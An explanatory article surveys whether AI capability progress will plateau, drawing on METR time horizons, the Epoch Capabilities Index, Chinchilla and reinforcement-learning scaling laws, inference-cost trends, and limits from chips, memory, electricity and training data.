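# Whether AI progress will plateau, and what slows institutions in using capable systems

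## What would count as a plateau, and how does it differ from slow adoption?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since the early 2020s, and researchers disagree about whether the improvement will continue. They also disagree about how soon hospitals, courts, banks and government offices will rely on systems that already work. The two questions are easy to confuse because daily life changes little whether a technology has stopped improving or nobody has adopted it. But progress in capability depends on ideas and resources, while adoption depends on permission, budgets and somebody willing to take responsibility for mistakes.

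Most of the argument concerns large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. These programs write text and computer code, and can increasingly operate other software as "agents".

### How developers make and run a model

Developers first pretrain a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. They run it over a vast body of text and adjust the numbers so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) with less error. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works best on checkable tasks, whose results a program can verify quickly, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow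 to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, as Newsroom America (2026) notes in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*.

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer. A developer can increase it by letting the model write out a longer chain of reasoning, or by running several attempts and keeping the best. Developers train reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was an early example, to work through a problem at length before answering.

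Developers can improve AI in three ways: by using more compute, gathering more or better data, or finding better algorithms for training and running models. They count compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) defines algorithmic progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a quarter of the operations, a developer with the same hardware in effect has four times as much compute. A shortage of compute, data or new algorithms therefore need not stop progress if the other two make up for it.

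### Plateau, slowdown, saturation, lag

AI progress has plateaued if capabilities reach a bounded level and then almost stop improving for a long time. Passenger aircraft are a useful comparison. Airliners today cruise at about the speed of 1960s jets. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound, so faster passenger flight was physically possible, but it was not economical. Fuel use per passenger kept falling, so whether aircraft plateaued depends on whether one measures speed or fuel efficiency.

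In a slowdown, progress continues at a lower rate. Suppose the length of task a model can complete has been doubling every four months, and the doubling time then increases to twelve months. Over three years, the length would grow eightfold instead of about five-hundredfold. Many forecasts would prove too high, but this would not be a plateau because the length would still be growing.

A benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks, saturates when scores get so close to the maximum that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. Ho and colleagues mention WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, on which o1 and its stronger successor o3 would both probably score close to full marks. A chart of WinoGrande scores goes flat at that point, whether or not models are still improving. Some tests flatten well below 100% because their answer keys contain errors.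 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Adoption lag is the delay between when a system can do a job and when institutions deploy it, meaning they use it in their regular work and let it affect decisions. For example, an insurer is lagging if an AI system could already decide claims well but the legal department has yet to let any AI system affect claims decisions. This is true even if the insurer's claims handlers draft letters with a chatbot on their own phones.

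An organisation may leave a system idle because its rules forbid using it, or because the system cannot do the organisation's actual work despite its test scores. OpenAI builds AI agents, so it has every reason to use them. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, as of October 2026, agents working on their own completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Slow procurement or fear of lawsuits can hardly explain the failures on the other tasks. Those failures are mostly limits of capability, and counting them as adoption lag would overrate what the systems can do.

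### The S-curve

Many growing quantities follow an S-curve: they grow almost exponentially at first, then bend, then level off under a ceiling. The standard form is the logistic function,

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the time at which y reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment equals r × (1 − y/K). When y stands at 1% of the ceiling, growth therefore still runs at 99% of its original rate. At 10% of the ceiling it runs at 90%, a difference that noisy data easily hide, even though only a tenfold increase remains.

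*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a methods page from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems, gives two reasons for not fitting an S-curve to METR's measurements. METR has seen no sign of growth slowing, and with data from only the early part of the curve, small differences greatly change the estimated ceiling. An independent re-analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that on a logarithmic scale, a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve with a ceiling all fit the data equally well. Their forecasts differ, however. The straight line puts the date when models could complete tasks that take a person 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, while the quadratic puts it between mid-2028 and early 2032. A good fit to exponential growth is therefore equally poor evidence for and against a ceiling ahead.

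A technology can also advance through a succession of S-curves, one for each method, as long as a new method takes off before the old one flattens. OpenAI's models may have advanced this way. In late 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of the company's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts text. Perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. However, OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text, the way its models split text into tokens changed along the way, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact.

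But evidence from outside the company points the same way. Ho and colleagues report that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024, in their data to late 2025, was a reasoning model. A trend line drawn in September 2024 would have been slightly too low. So when gains from one method flatten, that is only weak evidence of a plateau. It would be strong evidence if no other method were improving fast enough to replace it, and there may not always be one.

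### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because single tests saturate, long-run comparisons need a scale that outlasts them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score per model, which it estimates from many benchmarks together. The underlying statistical model, which Ho and colleagues set out, gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts

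score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units 88%, three units 95% and four units 98%. Each unit is the same gain in capability, but the first adds 23 points to the score, while the fourth, in the upper stretch of the curve called saturation, adds only 3.

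The scale can compare models that were never scored on the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. For example, if an old model and a middling one have both been scored on an easy test, and the middling model and a new one have both been scored on a hard test, the middling model's results make the old and new models comparable. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best fit the scores. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

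The data determine only the models' relative positions, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, but if the strongest models neared full marks on every component test, their capabilities would become hard to estimate. Epoch keeps adding benchmarks partly for that reason.

A single number also can't show specialisation. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The index excludes price and speed. Its component tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, are often unrealistic, and cover only part of the work that people pay for. Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, in which case the index overstates the model's capability.

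### The time horizon

METR's yardstick has a more intuitive unit. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to carry out tasks in those fields, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then has each AI model try each task, normally six times, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

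probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. The model's probability of success falls as t increases. It is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length, not the model's chance of success on each one. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

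The measure's omissions matter more for the plateau question. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and disputed standards of success. Horizons also vary greatly between fields. One of the measure's designers, writing for METR (2026), reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work, and notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

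Another weakness is the shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. If a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the long-task end of the curve precisely. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

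The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more robust than any single value on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis by a pseudonymous author, allowed for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is reassuring because a plateau is defined by the slope. But the re-analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also bias the slope.

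### One kind of progress on two charts

The ECI has risen in roughly a straight line, with a steeper stretch since 2024, while the time horizon has grown exponentially. The two charts can nevertheless describe the same progress. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores (on the paper's own scale, before Epoch's rescaling) with METR's horizons and found a close relation:

horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

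The formula gives GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, with 2.65, a horizon of about 3 hours. Halfway between them on the capability scale, the horizon is 26 minutes, so the same gain in capability adds about 22 minutes in the first half and about 155 in the second. Whenever capability rises by a fixed amount each year, the horizon multiplies by a fixed factor. At the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year, that factor is 7.6, which means the horizon doubles about every four months.

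Neither unit is the natural one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An apparent speedup or slowdown may therefore come partly from the choice of scale. But the choice of scale can't create the appearance of a complete stop, provided the tests still contain tasks hard enough to register an improvement, because the line is flat in points, minutes and the logarithm of minutes when capability no longer changes.

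Agreement between the two measures is also weaker confirmation than it looks. Test builders tend to write tasks that they expect models to manage within a year or two. The essay *General capability* suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both measures may be an artefact of this practice.

### Three expectations

Some researchers expect progress to continue at its recent pace or to accelerate, because AI systems now help to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far, though Anthropic redacted most of the data behind it. METR estimated that the company's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks was about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It foresaw nothing that would slow progress substantially over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion,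 according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Others expect current methods to level off unless somebody finds new ideas. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. If those gains do not carry over to other work, progress could flatten once models master the checkable tasks, and resume only with a new method.

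A third group accepts that capability will keep growing but doubts that its effects will keep pace. They see AI as an ordinary technology, like electricity, whose gains appear only after each industry changes its rules, contracts and working methods. Another doubling of the time horizon would then matter less to a hospital than whether its regulator and insurer let it use the system on the ward.

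## Do scaling laws predict a ceiling?

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or training compute. People who expect current methods to level off often cite them, and the best-known one does include a level of error that no model can get below, however large it is. But that limit applies to predicting text, and a model's abilities could keep improving after its text predictions stop getting better.

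### The formula for pretraining

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how best to spend a fixed amount of compute. They trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and described the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

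L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The loss on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs.

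A/N^α is the error due to the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the error due to limited training data, and it shrinks as D grows. Their sum is the reducible error. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, meaning its inherent unpredictability. For example, a model can't know in advance what name a novelist will give the next character, however much it is trained.

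Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to be trained on less data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

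The constants needed correcting, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published constants worse. Their version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The correction, which involved no new training runs, raised E, the estimated irreducible error, from 1.69 to 1.82. This lowered the estimate of Chinchilla's reducible error, its remaining room for improvement, from about 0.23 to about 0.16, a drop of almost a third.

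### Ten and a hundred times the compute

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the smallest reducible error. Making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less data. This lowers A/N^α by about α per cent and raises B/D^β by about β per cent. At the best split the two changes cancel, so

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Together with the budget C = 6ND, this makes the best N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the formula shows that both error terms fall as the same power of compute:

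reducible error ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.178).

Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.178), or 0.66. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.44. Halving it takes about 49 times the compute. Starting from Chinchilla, which was already close to the best split, the re-fitted formula gives:

| Training compute | Reducible error | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.157 | 1.974 |
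| 10 times | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 times | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 times | 0.046 | 1.863 |

The returns diminish. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.023, although each requires ten times as much compute as the one before. But improvement doesn't stop at any point. Each tenfold increase removes a third of the remaining reducible error, for as long as developers can find more chips, power, data and money. A chart of the raw loss would still look almost flat, since a thousand times the compute lowers it by less than 6%. Whether that amounts to a plateau in capability depends on how much capability improves as the loss falls by the last tenth of a point.

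The lower rows of the table are also much less certain than their three decimals suggest. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including Besiroglu and colleagues' reconstruction, and looked for other constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard method. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for the same loss. This is partly because the standard method often misses the best fit, but on artificial data, the predictions of two fits within 1% of the best one still differed 75-fold.

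The advice on balancing model size and training data is more reliable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much that advice depends on details of the original analysis and found it robust. The formula is therefore a good guide to dividing a compute budget, though it predicts poorly how much compute a distant improvement will need.

### What a lower loss is worth

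Even if researchers knew E exactly, it would set a minimum for prediction error but wouldn't limit a model's skill. Much of the loss comes from choices that involve no skill, such as whether a writer puts "big" or "large". Few tokens depend on getting a proof right, so a model can become much better at proofs while its average loss hardly changes. Training a model to reduce loss also teaches it to imitate. A model that had reached E on a collection of chess games would predict weak players' blunders along with strong players' moves, which is different from playing to win. Reinforcement learning instead rewards success, and it has taken some systems, such as those that play board games, beyond the best humans.

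It is hard to predict how much ability a given fall in loss will bring, partly because some abilities appear abruptly. On a benchmark with a slope of 4 in Ho and colleagues' S-curve formula, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 2% and a model one unit above it scores 98%. A series of steadily improving models would score near zero on this benchmark and then, within a generation or two, near 100%. The loss curve doesn't show when this jump will come, because the benchmark's difficulty for AI models is hard to estimate until some of them begin to succeed.

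Another reason is that small gains on single steps compound over long tasks, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes. Suppose that each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, and that one failure ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is then (1 − e)^n. With a failure rate of 1%, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 0.5% the length is 138 steps, and at 0.1% it is 693. If e fell in proportion to the reducible error, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the length by 1.5. Exponential growth in compute would then produce exponential growth in task length, even though each improvement in the loss was smaller than the last.

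This calculation has its own limits. For METR's time horizons to grow 7.6-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues' formula implies, it would require about 90,000 times more pretraining compute every year, which no developer has come near. Most of the growth must therefore have come from elsewhere, or step errors must fall much faster than the loss. Agents can also notice and repair some of their mistakes, so one failure need not ruin a task. However, there would be a real plateau if step errors had a floor that nobody could repair. For example, if 0.5% of steps went wrong however good the model was, perhaps because instructions are ambiguous, the task length would never exceed 138 steps.

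Analysts usually choose benchmarks after models have been tested on them. They tend to leave out saturated tests and tests that no model can do yet, so the remaining tests are those on which scores were changing. A close fit between loss and scores on these tests is weak evidence that loss will predict scores on the tests that matter after another hundredfold increase in compute.

### The curve for reinforcement learning

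Reinforcement learning has a scaling law with an explicit ceiling on performance. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), largely to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. With the symbols renamed to avoid confusion with the pretraining formula, their curve is

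R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s).

R is the share of attempts at unseen problems that succeed after the model has trained with reinforcement-learning compute C. R₀ is the starting share, R_max is the ceiling, and s is the steepness of the curve. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain. If s is 1, ten times C_mid brings 91% of the gain and a hundred times brings 99%, so more compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

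Some ceiling is inevitable because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems, but the ceilings Khatri and colleagues estimated were far lower. The highest among the training recipes they compared was 61%. Calculating the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling, R_max, from 52% to 61%, and larger models also had higher ceilings. Several other popular adjustments only changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so it can predict that one recipe will plateau, but not whether researchers will find a better one.

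It is also unclear how far ahead the curve can predict. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run and predicted the second half well, an extrapolation to twice the compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar range for mathematics and more variable results for coding and planning. It also reports that the flattening usually appears only late in training, at amounts of compute that most projects never reach. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits just as well as the S-curve. The straight line has no ceiling, though it must eventually fail because a success rate cannot exceed 100%.

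### Ord's argument about cost

The curve for test-time compute is similar. Scores rise in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the compute spent on each answer, probably because the line is the middle of an S-curve. In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord finds that 100 times more test-time compute commonly raises a score from about 20% to 80%, as it does on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Scores level off sooner for some combinations of model and test.

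A developer pays for training once and can spread the expense over all its users, but somebody has to pay for test-time compute with every answer. If a capability needs 30 times as much reasoning, each use costs 30 times as much, however many customers there are.

Ord then compares this with reinforcement learning, using two charts of AIME scores from OpenAI's announcement of o1. One plots scores against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against test-time compute. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, half the slope of the test-time chart. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes a 10,000-fold increase. OpenAI's chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Each GPT generation used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Ord estimates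 that matching one of these jumps, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take about 1,000 times more test-time compute or a million times more reinforcement-learning compute.

Scaling up reinforcement learning nevertheless added little to total training compute at first, because it began as a tiny share of the total. In Ord's illustration, o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, or by 9%. Once a developer uses equal amounts for both, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase. After that, the total grows almost as fast as the compute used for reinforcement learning. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal amounts by July 2025.

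Ord concluded that developers might get one more cheap tenfold increase and would then have to rely on test-time compute, which has recurring costs. On this view, part of the rapid progress since 2024 was a one-off. The accounting is hard to dispute, because a component that makes up most of a total can't grow much faster than the total, but the 10,000-fold estimate is much easier to challenge.

### The replies

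In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning pays off largely by letting models use longer reasoning. But OpenAI removed the compute figures from the charts that Ord used, and he estimated his slopes from only a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a widely used older method, though at much smaller scale. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases required, so Ord's 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold. Epoch AI also notes that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of test-time compute, a gain that comparing slopes on one mathematics test does not measure.

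AI progress showed no clear break in the year after Ord's essay. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. This is some evidence against an early end to the gains, but Ord had allowed for one more tenfold increase, and the index doesn't account for price.

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, disputes the idea that rising bills show falling efficiency. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models use more compute partly because they now complete larger tasks, which would also take a person longer. A better test is the cost relative to human labour. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the horizon has grown. This is a strong reply to the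 claim that longer tasks will soon be unaffordable. But at a 50% success rate, someone still has to find out which attempts failed, and for a long task that checking may cost more than the computation.

### How fast the price of a given performance falls

Epoch AI's main reply is that the burden of recurring costs is temporary. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold per year.

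In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) find the same range of price declines for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They attribute the declines to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. They also warn that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models, so a chart of top scores overstates the gain in performance per dollar.

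In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates an even faster fall. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, the lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, costs fall by 66% a quarter when a score is first achieved and by 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. If so, new capabilities are expensive only briefly, although developers who tune small models to well-known benchmarks make the fall look faster than it is.

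Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much less dramatic fall in prices by combining 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (range roughly 10% to 59%), but it did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not tell whether the price per completed task at constant capability had risen or fallen.

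Roodman tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen score, while Zhu estimates how prices vary with capability across the whole market, including models that few careful buyers would choose. Roodman's estimate rests on 87 models that were the cheapest for their performance. Zhu's data on completed tasks cover only 14 of them, and Zhu accepts that these data cannot test Roodman's estimate. A buyer who switches to the best offer every few months will see prices fall by something closer to Roodman's figure. An organisation that signs a long contract for one model will see little of that fall, because the prices of existing models hardly change.

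These figures don't show whether falling prices also make the most capable models better. If running the best models became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, a developer could buy that much more test-time compute for the same money. By Ord's rule, this would add roughly 20 to 30 percentage points a year to a score in the steep part of its curve. But some of the savings come from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one. Distillation makes an existing capability cheaper but doesn't help create the large model. Faster chips and more efficient ways of running models also help at the frontier, unless demand grows even faster. Epoch AI expects that a shortage of compute may soon raise the price of access to the most capable models, especially for agents working on long tasks, while everyday users move to smaller and cheaper ones.

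## Can computing power, electricity, data and money keep growing?

Pretraining keeps improving models, though at a diminishing rate, as long as developers can increase the compute. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in 2024, examined how long they might be able to do so. It noted that the training compute of the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone adoption at its peak (twofold) or human genome sequencing (3.3-fold). It considered four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency. Latency matters because a network must process its layers in order and finish each update to its parameters before starting the next, so beyond some point extra chips no longer make a training run finish sooner. The report concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030.

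Developers were still on that path in 2025. Epoch AI has since estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (range four to six). The largest run it lists, xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times larger. Developers would reach that size in spring 2029 with fivefold annual growth, or in late 2029 with fourfold growth. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 follow-up that Google DeepMind commissioned, again found that growth would probably continue through 2030. But the supply of chips has been growing more slowly than the largest training runs.

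### Chips and memory

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Google's chips show no such lull. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

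If training compute grows fivefold a year and chip supply 2.5-fold, the largest developers need twice the share of the world's chips each year. They have had room to expand because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Doubling that share every year would bring it to 100% around 2027. After that, training runs could grow faster than chip supply only if developers ran them for longer or took compute away from customers and experiments. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that customers' demand for tokens was already growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

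A 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run that lasted six months and got 40% of the maximum speed out of each chip would need the equivalent of about 32 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. That is about twice the computing power of all the AI chips in Epoch AI's sales database in January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). But Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months. The largest had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, later reached about 700,000. If the doubling continues at that rate, one site could handle the whole run in 2029.

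Memory may be the first constraint on the growth of computing power. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside its processor, or it spends much of its time waiting for data. HBM is a specialised form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and manufacturers make both from the same silicon wafers. Three companies produce about 90% of the world's DRAM. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a JP Morgan estimate that DRAM prices will have risen 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026. Micron, one of the three, expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

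Manufacturers have coped so far by diverting production from consumer goods. A Samsung executive expects HBM's share of DRAM output to rise from 20% in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027. This can't go on for long, because AI data centres will already take roughly 70% of the world's DRAM this year. Even if they took the rest, including all the memory that goes into phones and laptops, their supply would rise by only about 43%. Further growth depends on new factories, which take years to build, and on using memory more efficiently.

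Newer chips do help with that, at least for running models. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak computing speed grew only 2.6-fold. Epoch AI modelled how many requests each chip could serve at once if each request kept about 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory. This capacity also matters for training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to produce vast numbers of attempts. However, much of the gain came from one change of chip generation. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much of this work as the older H200, but the next chip, the VR200, can do only 2.2 times as much as the GB300. When Epoch AI checked the model against a real system, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

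### Electricity

The AI chips sold by January 2026 need over 10 gigawatts (GW) of power, roughly twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity doubled every seven months, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites rose about 43% a year. If both trends continue, a site able to hold a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run in 2029 would need about 16 GW, the output of about 16 large nuclear reactors, compared with 1.1 GW at New Carlisle.

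A country can have enough power stations and still be unable to supply a new data centre. The utility has to study the request and may need to build transmission lines and substations, which often takes longer than building the data centre. Electricity therefore tends to limit growth first by delaying projects at particular sites. Around Dublin, Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped granting new data-centre connections in the early 2020s. Residents can also block or delay a project by objecting to its noise, its water use or its effect on electricity bills.

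Developers can avoid waiting for a slow grid connection by generating their own power. xAI did this with gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, and met local opposition over the exhaust. Developers can also build where power is plentiful, agree to use less when demand peaks, or divide a training run among several sites linked by optical fibre. Dividing a run removes the need for 16 GW in one place, but the sites must exchange large amounts of data, and the total demand for electricity stays the same. The record for a single site was still rising in September 2026, so local delays had not yet stopped the largest projects.

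### Data

Developers pretrain models mostly on text written by people, and the stock of that text grows far more slowly than training compute. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the stock. It puts usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projects that developers will be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

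The re-fitted Chinchilla formula gives a date within that range. With the best split between model size and data, a run would use 300 trillion tokens at about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is nearly 80 times the compute of Grok 4, a level that fivefold annual growth would reach in early 2028. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 670 trillion tokens, more than twice the central estimate of the stock. The date would come sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, and later if they used much of the compute for reinforcement learning, which needs tasks instead of text.

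One remedy is to train on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over a dataset were almost as good as the same amount of fresh text, but that further passes added less and less. Repetition doesn't make the dates above any later, because Villalobos and colleagues had already allowed for it.

Synthetic data, which models write, could extend the supply of training data. It works best where a program can filter out mistakes. For example, a model can attempt a million mathematics problems, and developers can train the next model on only the correct solutions. Without such a check, the new model also learns the old one's errors, and its writing may become less varied. Developers also build training environments, which are simulated workplaces or software for reinforcement learning. Every attempt produces new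 training material, so well-designed tasks with reliable graders become the scarce resource.

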